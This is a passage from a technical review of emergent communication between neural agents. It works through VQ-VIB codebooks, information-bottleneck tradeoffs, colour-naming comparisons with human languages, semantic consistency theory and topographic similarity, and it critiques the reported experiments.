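The listener's slope now reaches z but not the codebook, so the training loss needs two more terms:

error + ‖sg[z] − c‖² + α ‖z − sg[c]‖²

The middle term pulls the chosen codebook vector towards z. The last one, the commitment term, pulls z towards the codebook vector so that the network's outputs don't wander off, and α is usually 0.25. With a step size of 0.1, the example gives:

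```
slope for A = 2 × (A − z) = (0.4, −0.8)
A ← (1, 0) − 0.1 × (0.4, −0.8) = (0.96, 0.08)

slope for z = (0.2, −0.6) + 0.25 × 2 × (z − A)
            = (0.2, −0.6) + (−0.1, 0.2) = (0.1, −0.4)
z ← (0.8, 0.4) − 0.1 × (0.1, −0.4) = (0.79, 0.44)
```

(Strictly, training moves z this way by changing the weights of the network that produced it.) The task pushes z upwards, the commitment term slightly reduces this movement, and A moves towards z.

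Over many steps, each codebook vector drifts towards the average of the outputs that select it. Since a network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, similar inputs usually get the same token or neighbouring ones. A softmax speaker has to learn this mapping separately for each token.

B and C do not move in this step. A vector that no output selects stays where it started, so a codebook can end up with only a few vectors in use, which is called codebook collapse. *Personalized Digital Semantic Communication for Image Transmission with Vision-Language Models* adds a term that rewards even use of the codebook to counter this.

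### Reward, reconstruction and bits

*Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* (Tucker, Levy and colleagues, 2022) combines a codebook with a broader theory of what makes a good language. Its method, the vector-quantized variational information bottleneck (VQ-VIB), builds on a finding by Zaslavsky and colleagues that human vocabularies for colour, and for several other subjects, come close to the best possible tradeoff between complexity and informativeness. Complexity is the mutual information between the speaker's input and its message, or roughly the number of bits the message carries about the input. Informativeness is how well a listener can recover what the speaker had in mind, whatever the task.

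The most useful words for a task may not be the most informative ones. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, use the example of a passenger who must keep an inattentive driver going straight with a language of only two words. The best words for this task are "straight" and "veering". If 20 of the 360 degrees count as straight and all angles are equally likely, the message carries only 0.31 bits, and a driver who hears "veering" knows almost nothing about the angle. Splitting the circle into halves is best for reconstructing the angle. That message carries a full bit and would help with other tasks, such as turning left or right, but the dividing line may run through the range that counts as straight.

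VQ-VIB's objective contains all three considerations. Training maximises

λ_U E[U(x, y)] − λ_I E[D(m_x ‖ m̂_c)] − λ_C I(x; c)

where x is the speaker's input, c the token, y the listener's action and U the reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares m_x, the speaker's belief about the input, with m̂_c, the belief the listener reconstructs from the token. I(x; c) is the complexity.

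When λ_U is the only weight above zero, agents learn only what the task rewards. With λ_I alone, they describe the input in as much detail as the channel allows. With λ_C alone, they learn to communicate nothing, for example by always sending the same token, so their messages carry 0 bits.

The divergence and the mutual information are impractical to compute for large problems, so training uses substitutes. A separate decoder network is trained to reproduce x from the token, and its squared error replaces the divergence. Estimating the complexity requires a noisy speaker. The speaker's network produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension, the program draws z from that bell curve, and the nearest codebook vector becomes the token. If μ is (0.8, 0.4) and σ is 0.5 in both dimensions, the speaker with the three-vector codebook sends A about 71 per cent of the time and B most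 of the rest.

The penalty is the divergence between this bell curve and a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one dimension it equals

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

An input with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 has a complexity of 2.32 nats, or 3.3 bits after dividing by ln 2. An input with μ = 0.5 and σ = 1 has a complexity of 0.18 bits. The token depends on the input only through z, so the average number of bits it carries about the input can't exceed the average complexity. As λ_C rises, the bell curves for different inputs move towards zero, spread out and overlap, and the speaker stops distinguishing those inputs. The codebook still has K vectors, but the speaker uses fewer of them.

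Tucker and colleagues also added a small term that favours fewer tokens when two languages are otherwise equally good. The 2026 image-transmission method has a term with the opposite effect, which encourages even use of the tokens to fill the channel. The 2025 paper adds a second version of VQ-VIB in which z is deterministic and the token is chosen at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−squared distance). For z = (0.8, 0.4) and the original codebook, the probabilities are 67 per cent for A, 30 for B and 3 for C.

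### More reward for the same number of bits

Tucker and colleagues trained teams in the nine-point and uniform navigation worlds of 2021, but let the speaker send only one message, at the start. They compared VQ-VIB with speakers that sent real-valued messages, one-hot tokens or prototype tokens. All the speakers had the same listener, decoder and three-part training objective. After the teams had learned to communicate, the researchers slowly raised λ_C and recorded how reward fell as the messages became simpler.

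VQ-VIB earned more reward than one-hot or prototype tokens at any given complexity. Raising the number of tokens from 9 to 100 in the uniform world brought VQ-VIB close to real-valued messages, but helped the other two much less. A higher λ_I made every kind of speaker learn faster and reach a higher reward, so that benefit comes from the objective, not the codebook. Tucker and colleagues show the comparison at equal complexity only as curves fitted through scattered points, and they don't report a number for the size of the gap.

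The complexity measure used in these worlds also has a problem. *Supplementary Material for Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* (2022) defines complexity for a one-hot speaker as the divergence between its token probabilities and equal probabilities for all K tokens. A speaker that always sends the same token for the same input then scores log₂ K, which is 6.6 bits for 100 tokens, even if it uses only nine of them and so conveys at most 3.2 bits. It can lower its score by choosing more randomly or by spreading each meaning over a dozen synonyms, but not by using a small vocabulary reliably. The VQ-VIB measure doesn't contain K, so unused tokens don't raise the score. This could partly explain why a bigger vocabulary helped VQ-VIB more.

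VQ-VIB also earned more reward than one-hot tokens in a colour game. The complexity measure is probably sounder there, because the researchers compared the agents with a theoretical limit stated in terms of the mutual information itself. So the advantage seems real, though its size is uncertain.

Prototype tokens did about as well as one-hot tokens, which is a problem for the 2021 argument. Prototypes, like codebook vectors, are learned points in a continuous space, so if such points were enough, prototypes should have done better than one-hot tokens. (Unlike the original, the 2022 version of the prototypes added random noise to each token before sending it.) VQ-VIB differs in how the speaker chooses a token. When a complexity penalty forces the speaker to be imprecise, its random errors land on neighbouring tokens, which tend to have similar meanings, so the listener does only slightly worse.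 A softmax speaker can learn to make equally harmless errors, but it has to learn which tokens are similar.

That explanation is plausible, and Tucker and colleagues offer a similar one, but nobody has tested it in isolation. One way to do so would be to train VQ-VIB speakers whose listeners receive the token's number as a one-hot vector. If those teams did as well as teams that send learned vectors, the benefit would come from how the speaker chooses tokens, and sending the vectors would be unnecessary.

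### Colour names in 110 languages

The World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 languages, all from non-industrialised societies, name 330 coloured chips. For each language, the data give the probability that a speaker uses a given name for a given chip. If 80 per cent of speakers call a chip by one word and 20 per cent by another, the two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for that chip.

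In the colour game, the speaker sees one chip as three coordinates in CIELAB, blurred by random noise. CIELAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. The listener receives the token and must pick the right chip out of two. The agents could use up to 330 tokens, enough for one per chip. After they had learned the game, λ_C rose step by step, which produced a series of languages from complex to simple.

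The researchers then matched each human language with the most similar one from the series. Their measure is 0 if two languages group the colours identically, whatever the names, and close to 1 if knowing a colour's name in one language doesn't help predict its name in the other. They also measured how far each artificial language fell short of the best possible compromise between complexity and informativeness. Lower is better in both columns.

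| Source of the languages | Distance from human languages | Shortfall from the best compromise |
|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB, all three terms | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| One-hot tokens, all three terms | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| VQ-VIB, reward only | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Theoretical optimum, without reward | 0.18 | 0 |

One-hot and VQ-VIB agents thus came equally close to human colour naming. The objective makes the difference, since VQ-VIB agents trained for reward alone were much further away. Tucker and colleagues did not find the tie surprising, because information bottleneck theory concerns which inputs share a token, not where the tokens lie. Part of the gap between 0.16 and 0.42 may come from the matching procedure. Raising λ_C yields languages at many levels of complexity, so there are many candidates to match with each human language, whereas the agents trained for reward alone stayed within a narrow range of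 complexity.

Tucker and colleagues found that agents using one-hot tokens do about as well as VQ-VIB when they train with the informativeness and complexity terms. VQ-VIB scores better in the 2025 paper's main table (0.15 versus 0.42 for one-hot tokens), but the one-hot agents there trained without those terms.

In complex VQ-VIB languages, the codebook vectors form a circle of hues with black and white in the middle. In a workshop version of the 2022 work, Tucker and colleagues correlated the distance between two tokens with the distance between the colours they stand for, and found an r² of 0.97 for VQ-VIB and 0.76 for one-hot tokens.

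The 0.76 is odd, since one-hot tokens should score 0, as they did in the lost-child game. The most likely reason is that the calculation included pairs in which both colours have the same token, so that both distances are 0. For example, if three tokens have colours 30, 50 and 70 units apart, and the calculation includes all nine ordered pairs, even each token with itself, one-hot tokens get an r² of 0.76 merely because identical tokens are closer than different ones. The same effect would inflate the figure for VQ-VIB. It is fairer to compare the variation each leaves unexplained, which is 3 per cent for VQ-VIB and 24 per cent for one-hot tokens. That is still strong evidence that the codebook vectors reflect the colours. But the speaker received the colours in a space where similar ones were already close together, so the agents preserved these distances and did not have to discover them.

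In another version of the game, the speaker also saw the wrong chip. When that chip was orange, the speaker distinguished more finely among oranges and yellows, and when it was purple, among purples.

### New photographs and translation into English

In *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022) asked whether VQ-VIB agents can talk about things they have never seen, and compared the agents' token space to the word embeddings of natural language. The 2025 paper describes experiments on the same questions more fully.

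The agents played a discrimination game with ManyNames, a set of 25,000 photographs, each named by about 36 English speakers. The speaker saw 512 numbers that an image classifier had computed from the photograph. The researchers took the most common name for each photograph, 442 names in all, and picked a fifth of these names for training. The test used only photographs that nobody had given any of the training names.

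Accuracy on the new photographs rose with λ_I for all types of speaker. Teams with equally informative messages did about equally well whichever type of token they used, so VQ-VIB's advantage was that it could learn more informative messages. One-hot agents were hard to train. With the complexity weight used for the other agents, their accuracy never rose above 50 per cent, the accuracy of guessing between two photographs, so the researchers set the one-hot agents' complexity weight to zero.

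Agents using a version of VQ-VIB that joins four codebook vectors into one message had the largest advantage. They picked the right photograph out of 32 about 60 per cent of the time, more than three times as often as one-hot or prototype agents. Those agents sent only one token each, so much of the advantage comes from the larger number of possible messages. With 100 vectors to choose from at each position, four positions would allow 100 million messages.

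A plot of the tokens suggests how the agents handled unfamiliar objects. The speaker placed photographs of sheep, which were new to it, near those of dogs and horses, which it had seen in training. The image classifier gives similar animals similar numbers, and the network tends to keep similar inputs together, so a sheep ends up close to a token that the listener can already interpret.

To test translation, the researchers fitted a linear map between the agents' tokens and the GloVe vectors of English names for the same photographs. A simulated English speaker then named a photograph, the map turned the name's GloVe vector into a message, and the trained listener had to find the photograph. The listener's accuracy rose as the agents' language became more informative, then levelled off once the language was as informative as the English names. A second test, without the map, correlated the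 pairwise distances between the tokens for 100 photographs with those between their GloVe vectors. The correlation was around 0 for uninformative languages, peaked for VQ-VIB at about the informativeness of English, and fell again when the agents made finer distinctions than English speakers do.

This is the closest that invented tokens have come to word embeddings in these experiments, because the agents saw no text. English still influenced the training. The two photographs in each round always had different common names, so the agents earned rewards for distinctions that English makes. The image classifier had also learned from pictures that people had labelled.

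### Two objects in one photograph

Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, made the ManyNames game more like conversation. Speaker and listener both saw two objects from one photograph, such as a batter and another baseball player, and the speaker had to indicate one of them. The researchers trained 270 pairs of agents with a codebook of 3,000 vectors and many combinations of the three weights, which add up to 1. Afterwards, they tested what the tokens meant when the speaker saw one object alone, and measured the distance from English on a scale from 0 to 1.

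| Weights | Correct choices | Distance from English | Difference from English in vocabulary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 95% | 0.84 | 559 |
| Informativeness only | 83% | 0.60 | 1,687 |
| Complexity only | 58% | 0.99 | 381 |
| Best match with English | 72% | 0.55 | 22 |

The best match had weights of 0.005 for reward, 0.98 for informativeness and 0.015 for complexity. Reward adds only 0.005 × 0.72 = 0.004 to the total, against 0.98 × 0.23 = 0.23 for the reconstruction error. The small weight on complexity has a much larger effect, since without it the agents use well over a thousand words too many. Gualdoni and colleagues conclude that all three pressures are needed, but informativeness alone already reaches 0.60, which is most of the closeness to English.

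They also chose the best weights by comparing the agents with the same English data that the table reports, so the match looks slightly better than it would on new data. The distance fell to 0.45 for objects that are typical of their category. The experiment had no one-hot agents, so it is evidence about the objective, not the form of the tokens.

### Rounding instead of a codebook

Discrete messages don't require a learned codebook. In *Emergent Quantized Communication*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2023) had the speaker produce a list of real numbers, scaled them to between 0 and 1, and rounded each to one of a few evenly spaced values. With ten values, 0.12, 0.58 and 0.31 become 1, 6 and 3. A list of L numbers with v possible values each allows v^L messages. They also tried rounding during training, using the straight-through trick to get gradients past the rounding, but rounding only after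 training worked about as well.

They tried four games with artificial objects, photographs and customers' questions to a bank. Rounded messages worked as well as real-valued ones in all four. One-hot tokens trained with the Gumbel-softmax did much worse, especially when the listener had many candidates. In a test with 1,000 artificial objects, the speaker using single one-hot tokens produced 58 different messages, while the speaker using rounded messages produced 1,000.

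Most of this gap comes from how much information a message can hold. A one-hot token from a vocabulary of 100 carries at most 6.6 bits, while 100 rounded numbers with ten possible values each can carry 332. Capacity doesn't explain the whole gap, because one-hot tokens sent in sequences could form a million different messages and still did worse. Carmeli and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training on sequences. Rounding each number to one of only two values still worked almost perfectly once the list was long enough.

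These messages are very unlike words. In all four games, the speaker sent a different message for nearly every input. This made sense in three of them, where the listener had to identify one particular object, but in the fourth the listener only had to name one of 77 types of question. A complexity penalty like VQ-VIB's discourages such specific messages.

### Codebooks for teams of agents since 2025

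Codebooks are now a common way to shorten agents' messages. *Information Bottleneck Meets Quantization* (2026) treats VQ-VIB as a standard way to combine the bottleneck with a codebook, and proposes a different loss that directly rewards keeping the information a task needs. *AI Mother Tongue* (2025) bases agents' symbols on VQ-VAE and mentions later variants that reduce codebook collapse.

The most detailed recent experiment on teams is the simulated rescue mission of Farooq and Iqbal. Their objective resembles VQ-VIB's, but it favors messages that predict the team's reward instead of the speaker's input, so nothing encourages a language useful for other tasks. They also train a gate that decides when an agent should speak. The agents used about 800 bits per mission, compared with 2,800 when they shared everything they saw.

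The gate seems to matter more than the codebook. Agents that had the same kind of codebook but spoke at random moments used 1,400 bits and succeeded in 22.1 per cent of missions, while agents with the trained gate succeeded in 38.8 per cent. None of the teams used one-hot tokens.

The statistics also call for caution. With eight runs per method and standard deviations of about 2 points, the 25-point lead over teams that could not communicate should give a t-value (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 23, but Farooq and Iqbal report 4.82. Their method's gain over a full-sharing team with a network of equal size is 2.7 points, with a p-value of 0.048 that does not meet the 0.01 threshold they set. All the missions took place in one artificial world, a limit they acknowledge. The saving in bits is large enough to be credible despite these problems, but the experiment provides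 little evidence that meaningful distances between tokens helped the teams.

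## Where similarity between invented messages comes from

Agents that invent their symbols have no word co-occurrence to learn from, so any similarity between their messages for "dog" and "horse" must come from the game or the agents. Zion et al. examined the training objective as a possible source and proved that the best codes for reconstruction games and discrimination games can differ greatly.

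### Two definitions and four numbers

There are often fewer messages than inputs, so several inputs have to share a message. Zion et al. call a code semantically consistent if two random inputs with the same message are closer together, on average, than two random inputs of any kind. They measure closeness by squared distance, and the average squared distance between two random inputs is twice the variance. The condition therefore becomes

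average variance within a message < variance of all inputs

Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10, all equally likely, and the speaker has two messages, A and B. The variance of the four numbers is 16.25.

| Inputs for A | Inputs for B | Average variance within a message | Semantically consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 9, 10 | 0.25 | yes |
| 1, 9 | 2, 10 | 16 | yes, barely |
| 1, 10 | 2, 9 | 16.25 | no |

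The middle row shows how weak the condition is. A code meets it if the messages account for any of the variance at all.

Semantic consistency also ignores distances between messages. Zion et al. therefore define a stricter property, spatial meaningfulness, which makes the same comparison for inputs whose messages are close as well as for those whose messages are identical. In the simplest case, "close" means no further apart than the two nearest distinct messages. To see the difference, give each number its own two-token message and count messages as close if they differ in at most one token:

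| Message for 1 | Message for 2 | Message for 9 | Message for 10 | Average squared distance, close messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | AB | BA | BB | 21.7 |
| AA | BB | AB | BA | 43.0 |

The average over all pairs is 32.5, so only the first code is spatially meaningful. (The averages include pairs of identical numbers.) Both codes are semantically consistent, because no two numbers share a message.

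Single one-hot tokens can never meet the stricter definition, because all pairs count as close and the two averages are the same.

### Reconstruction as k-means clustering

In the reconstruction game that Zion et al. analysed, the loss is the squared distance between the listener's answer and the input. They assume that the listener can compute any function of the message. If the speaker sends A for both 1 and 2, the listener's best answer to A is their mean, 1.5, since the mean minimises the average squared error. The remaining error is the variance within each message, weighted by how often the speaker sends it:

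loss = Σ_m P(m) × Var(inputs that share m)

K-means, a standard method for sorting points into k groups, also minimises this. The variance within the groups and the variance between them add up to a constant total, so reducing one increases the other. If the speaker can produce at least one semantically consistent code, all its best codes are semantically consistent.

Training can follow the steps of the k-means algorithm if the designer trains one agent at a time. Suppose the listener starts by answering 5 to A and 6 to B. The speaker's best response is to send A for 1 and 2, and B for 9 and 10. The listener then moves its answers to the means of these groups, 1.5 and 9.5, and the pair has reached the best possible code.

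Similarity between invented messages comes from the distance measure in the loss, which the designer chose. Zion et al. assume that this distance reflects meaning. That is doubtful for distances between raw pixels, and they suggest using the internal activations of a pretrained network instead. The same reasoning applies to the informativeness term in VQ-VIB, whose decoder also learns from squared error.

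It doesn't apply to every game that people call reconstruction. In many, the listener assigns a probability to each possible input and the loss depends only on the probability of the right one, so a near miss is no better than a wild guess. The best codes for this game maximise the mutual information between inputs and messages, which takes no account of distance, and Zion et al. class it as a kind of discrimination. (A listener that predicts colour and shape separately still gets some credit for a partly correct answer.)

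### Discrimination and the frequency of messages

In the basic discrimination game, chance picks the wrong candidates. The best listener discards every candidate for which the speaker would have sent a different message, and divides its probability equally among the rest. Its loss therefore depends on how many wrong candidates happen to share the target's message. With one wrong candidate, the best speaker minimises

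Σ_m P(m)²

which is the chance that the two candidates have the same message. The formula contains the frequencies of the messages but nothing about the inputs. The sum is smallest when all messages are equally frequent, and Zion et al. prove that equal frequencies are also optimal with more candidates. A speaker that assigns inputs to messages at random is therefore optimal, as long as it uses all the messages equally often.

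The listener succeeds 75 per cent of the time with each of the three codes in the first table, because half the time the other candidate has a different message, and otherwise the listener guesses. A code that uses A for 1, 2 and 9 and B for 10 succeeds only 69 per cent of the time, although its average variance within a message is 9.5, lower than in the last two rows.

Zion et al. use a similar counterexample, with the whole numbers from −6 to 6 except 0. Six messages each stand for a number and its negative. The two numbers for each message average 0, so the messages account for none of the variance, yet the code is optimal. The example depends on measuring similarity by ordinary distance, as the definition does. By another measure, 5 and −5 could count as similar because they have the same absolute value.

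The result also changes if the wrong candidates aren't chosen at random. If they always have a different label from the target, the best codes tend to use the same message for inputs with the same label. If they always have the same label as the target, the best codes separate inputs with the same label.

### Smooth listeners

For spatial meaningfulness, Zion et al. replace the unrestricted listener with one that meets two conditions. It must be smooth, meaning that its answers to two close messages differ by at most 0.21σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the inputs. It must also be accurate, meaning that when the speaker sends the best possible messages for it, every answer is within 0.5σ of the input.

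Now suppose two inputs have close messages. Each input is within 0.5σ of the listener's answer to its message, and the two answers are within 0.21σ of each other, so the inputs are at most 1.21σ apart. Their squared distance is at most about 1.46σ², which is less than the average of 2σ² for random pairs. So in a reconstruction game, every speaker that is optimal for such a listener has a spatially meaningful code. In the discrimination game, the code that pairs each number with its negative is again a counterexample.

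Under these conditions, if distance is the number of tokens that differ, the listener's answers to any two four-token messages can be at most 0.83σ apart. No listener can meet both conditions when messages are single one-hot tokens, because all the tokens are close to each other and any two inputs would have to be within 1.21σ of each other. A smooth listener needs messages at different distances, which learned token vectors can provide.

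### Shapes and handwritten digits

Zion et al. tested their results on two sets of images. Shapes contains pictures of a single object with a random shape, colour and position, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. The speaker sent messages of four tokens from a vocabulary of 10, and the agents trained with the Gumbel-softmax. For each message, they measured the variance among the images that shared it, using activations from a pretrained image network. They compared this with a random baseline that shuffled the images between messages but kept the number of images per message the same.

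| Images | Game in training | Right choice out of 41 | Messages used | Variance below the random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | reconstruction | 32% | 307 | 48% |
| Shapes | discrimination | 62% | 252 | 18% |
| Digits | reconstruction | 88% | 2,524 | 64% |
| Digits | discrimination | 79% | 402 | 31% |
| Digits | discrimination, other candidates always a different digit | 87% | 287 | 24% |

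As the theory predicts, reconstruction grouped similar images much more tightly than discrimination, but discrimination still did better than the random baseline. The theorem allows arbitrary codes but doesn't make them likely, and a network that gives similar outputs for similar inputs will tend to avoid them. Agents trained on discrimination used fewer messages than those trained on reconstruction, even though their objective favours using as many as possible. Zion et al. acknowledge this gap but do not resolve it.

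Zion et al. tested spatial meaningfulness directly, but the results were inconclusive. They divided the ten tokens into five pairs and allowed each message to use tokens from only one pair. This made five clusters of 16 messages, with messages from different clusters differing in all four positions. If close messages have similar meanings, images in the same cluster should be alike. On Shapes, the variance within clusters was 4.4 per cent below the random baseline for reconstruction and 2.9 per cent below it for discrimination. On the digits, it was 6.8 per cent below for reconstruction and 9.2 per cent below for discrimination, the reverse of the predicted order. Zion et al. suspect that the clusters were too large. The theorem about neighbouring messages therefore has no experimental support yet.

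There is better evidence that reconstruction produces more useful codes. *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (2020) compared how well languages worked in several games, and the language from a reconstruction game generalised better across them than the one from a discrimination game.

### Agents that communicate about noise

The theory helps to explain a strange result in *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018), which rebuilt the discrimination game of Lazaridou and colleagues with 100 tokens. In one version, the agents saw the same two photographs. In the other, they saw different photographs of the same two things, such as two different beavers. After training, the researchers replaced the photographs with vectors of random numbers. Agents from the first version still chose correctly 95 per cent of the time and agents from the second 87 per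 cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also measured the similarity between each agent's internal representations of the images. In the first version, the speaker's and listener's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with the similarities in the original input, which came from an image classifier. For example, the similarity between two pictures of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 inside the speaker, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

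Agents can succeed in a discrimination game with messages that describe nothing a person would recognise, so success on noise is compatible with the theory. The theorem assumes that the speaker sees only the target, but here it saw both candidates, which makes an arbitrary code even easier. If the candidates are two numbers, the speaker can send A for "the larger one" and B for "the smaller one", and the listener will be right whenever the numbers differ, even if neither agent has seen them before. The agents seem to have done something like this. When the researchers swapped the target and the other candidate in pairs of noise vectors, the speaker's most likely token changed in more than 99 per cent of cases. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) offers a related explanation, that agents can succeed by computing a kind of fingerprint from low-level details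 of the image.

### One-hot tokens in sequence

The strongest alternative to learned token vectors is to send several one-hot tokens in a row. The 2021 argument's first premise, that one-hot tokens are all equally far apart, is true of single tokens but not of sequences, because two sequences can share some of their tokens. Sequences are also the usual choice. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025), for example, uses sequences of one-hot vectors in a discrimination game and describes its system as about as "vanilla" as any in the field.

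The Hamming distance between two messages of the same length is the number of positions in which they differ. If the one-hot vectors of each message are joined end to end, the squared distance between two messages is twice their Hamming distance, and their dot product is the number of positions in which they agree. Suppose the agents use this code:

| Object | Message | Dot product with the message for "red circle" |
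|---|---|---|
| red circle | AA | 2 |
| red square | AB | 1 |
| blue circle | BA | 1 |
| blue square | BB | 0 |

In a linear model like the animal classifier, a training step on "red circle" therefore changes the score of "red square" by half as much as it changes the score of "red circle". A listener that has trained on the first three messages has also trained every weight it needs for BB, the message for "blue square", so it has a good chance of understanding BB the first time. Neither effect requires learned vectors on the channel.

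The parts themselves are still equally far apart, so sequences help with new combinations of familiar parts but not with new parts, such as a token for orange.

### Measuring shared structure

Topographic similarity is the usual measure of whether similar inputs have similar messages. Researchers calculate the distance between every pair of inputs and between the corresponding messages, then take the Spearman rank correlation of the two lists. For objects with attributes, the distance between inputs is usually the number of attributes that differ. The distance between messages is the Hamming distance or the edit distance. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one message into the other, so it also works for messages of different lengths. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) uses edit distance, and *From Signals to Structure*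 (2026), which studies language models playing a discrimination game, uses Hamming distance.

The code in the table above has a topographic similarity of 1. Swapping the messages for "red square" and "blue square" lowers it to −0.5. The second token still indicates the shape in every message, and all four messages are still different, so a listener can decode them perfectly. The score falls because the first token's meaning now depends on the second.

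Topographic similarity takes all pairs of inputs into account, while spatial meaningfulness considers only pairs with close messages. Zion et al. prefer spatial meaningfulness because very different messages can mean the same thing, as two captions for one picture may. In their experiments on Shapes, topographic similarity was 0.34 for agents trained on reconstruction and 0.09 for agents trained on discrimination. On the digits, it was about 0.36 for both.

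### Whether generalisation needs shared parts

In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) asked whether agents need messages built from parts to describe new combinations. Their inputs had two to four attributes, with 4 to 100 possible values each. The speaker sent a sequence of tokens, and the listener had to name the value of every attribute. The researchers trained the agents on 90 per cent of the combinations and tested them on the rest.

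Agents handled new combinations almost perfectly when the inputs were varied enough. Both the variety and the number of examples mattered. With about 9,000 training examples in each case, accuracy on new combinations was 92.7 per cent when each of two attributes had 100 values, but 22.8 per cent when each had 200. Accuracy fell because the examples covered a much smaller share of the possible combinations.

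Accuracy was almost unrelated to topographic similarity and to two other measures of structure. The correlation was significant for at least one measure in only 4 of 141 settings, about as many as chance would produce at the threshold of 0.01. In one setting examined closely, languages with over 98 per cent accuracy had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64. The test was weak, though, because most settings had about ten training runs, and with so few a correlation has to be about 0.8 to reach that threshold.

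Shared parts in messages helped new listeners. Chaabouni and colleagues froze speakers that generalised well and trained new listeners on their messages. Listeners with the original design tended to learn faster when a language had higher topographic similarity (a correlation of 0.87) and to do better on new combinations (0.79). For listeners with a simpler network, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.48.

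### Partners that overfit

A later experiment gives a reason for the missing correlation. In *Emergent Communication*, Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022) split the loss of a reconstruction game into two parts. The information loss measures how ambiguous the messages are, and the co-adaptation loss measures how far the listener is from the best possible listener for the speaker. If a message fits two objects equally well, the information loss is 1 bit. If it fits only one, but the listener gives that object a probability of one half, the co-adaptation loss is 1 bit.

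Rita and colleagues trained agents on 4,000 of the million possible objects with six attributes of ten values each. The information loss soon fell to almost zero on both training and new objects, so the speaker's messages were unambiguous. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones, because the listener was memorising the speaker's messages. This also made the language worse, since the speaker learns from the listener's success.

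As a remedy, Rita and colleagues replaced the listener with an untrained one after every update of the speaker, and stopped its training as soon as its performance on a separate set of objects stopped improving. They measured generalisation with yet another listener, trained from scratch:

| Treatment of the listener | Accuracy on new objects | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained continuously, as usual | 0.58 | 0.22 |
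| Continuous, with two standard changes against overfitting | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Replaced after every update and stopped early | 0.95 | 0.39 |

Topographic similarity and generalisation now rose and fell together. Continuous training had kept the languages' scores low and close together, which may be why Chaabouni and colleagues saw no relation. An unambiguous code loses no information whether or not its messages share parts, so the pressure towards shared parts comes from a listener that has to learn the code from a limited number of examples. The smooth listener in the theorem of Zion et al. plays a similar role.

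The link did not extend to photographs. In discrimination games on 1 per cent of the training pictures, replacing the listener raised accuracy from 0.39 to 0.69 for faces and from 0.51 to 0.64 for ImageNet, but these gains did not accompany gains in topographic similarity.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) helps to reconcile the two findings. It reports that the regularity of an invented language correlates strongly with generalisation early in training, but that the correlation disappears once the language is regular enough to generalise reliably. It attributes low scores to variation in invented languages, which, like human ones, have several ways to express the same thing. This variation hides their structure from the usual measures.

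The scores remain low. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) compared invented languages with human ones and found lower topographic similarity in all but one of the invented languages, which scored 0.507. Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, tried to raise it in a reconstruction game based on squared error. They trained each new generation of speakers to make the previous listener draw the same picture, and added a term that increases the Hamming distance between messages. Topographic similarity rose from 0.259 to 0.295 on pictures of coloured objects and from 0.13 to 0.16 on pictures of a robot arm. The first gain is only about one standard error of the difference. Squared error evidently doesn't produce much shared structure by itself, at least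 in images.

A designer can also teach the parts directly. In *CtD*, agents first play a game in which the speaker sees several targets with one thing in common, for example a blue circle and a blue square, and learns a codebook vector for "blue". It then describes new objects by combining these vectors. The agents reached perfect accuracy on several data sets, and sometimes could describe new combinations without training on combinations. But the researchers decided what the parts would be by choosing the groups of targets. They also set the length of each message to the number of concepts in the phrase. They do not expect agents to generalise to a concept outside the codebook, such as "square" after learning "red" and "triangle".

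Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, studied the opposite problem, in which the parts are familiar but the game becomes harder. A message that means "dog" is enough when the other candidates are cars, but not when they are other dogs. Agents trained on easy candidates lost accuracy when the candidates became more alike or the pictures contained more objects. Samiei and colleagues gave the speaker an internal listener so that it can test a message and lengthen it if necessary before sending it. The speaker has a codebook of learned vectors, but its partner receives only the entry numbers, not the distances between the vectors.

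## Whether invented languages carry the word statistics that embeddings are learned from

Agents have no text in their own symbols when training begins, but they produce it as they play. Researchers could record every message and train Word2Vec or GloVe on the collection, as they would on Wikipedia. The vectors would be useful only if tokens appear alongside other tokens and different tokens have different neighbours.

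### One token has no neighbours

Suppose the speaker sends a single token per round: 1 for a cat, 2 for a dog and 3 for a car. Each message is then a separate one-word text, so the context window around the word is empty. Skip-gram has no real pairs to train on, so it makes no false pairs either, and the three vectors keep their random starting values. GloVe's 3-by-3 table of counts is all zeros, and GloVe gives zero counts a weight of zero, so its error is 0 whatever the vectors are.

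Running the rounds together into one long text doesn't help if chance picks each object afresh. Among 9,000 pairs of adjacent tokens, each of the nine ordered pairs will occur about 1,000 times, so the PMI of tokens 1 and 2 is

log₂(1,000 × 9,000 / (3,000 × 3,000)) = 0

The other eight values are also 0, so by these counts a cat is no more similar to a dog than to a car, even if the agents communicate perfectly.

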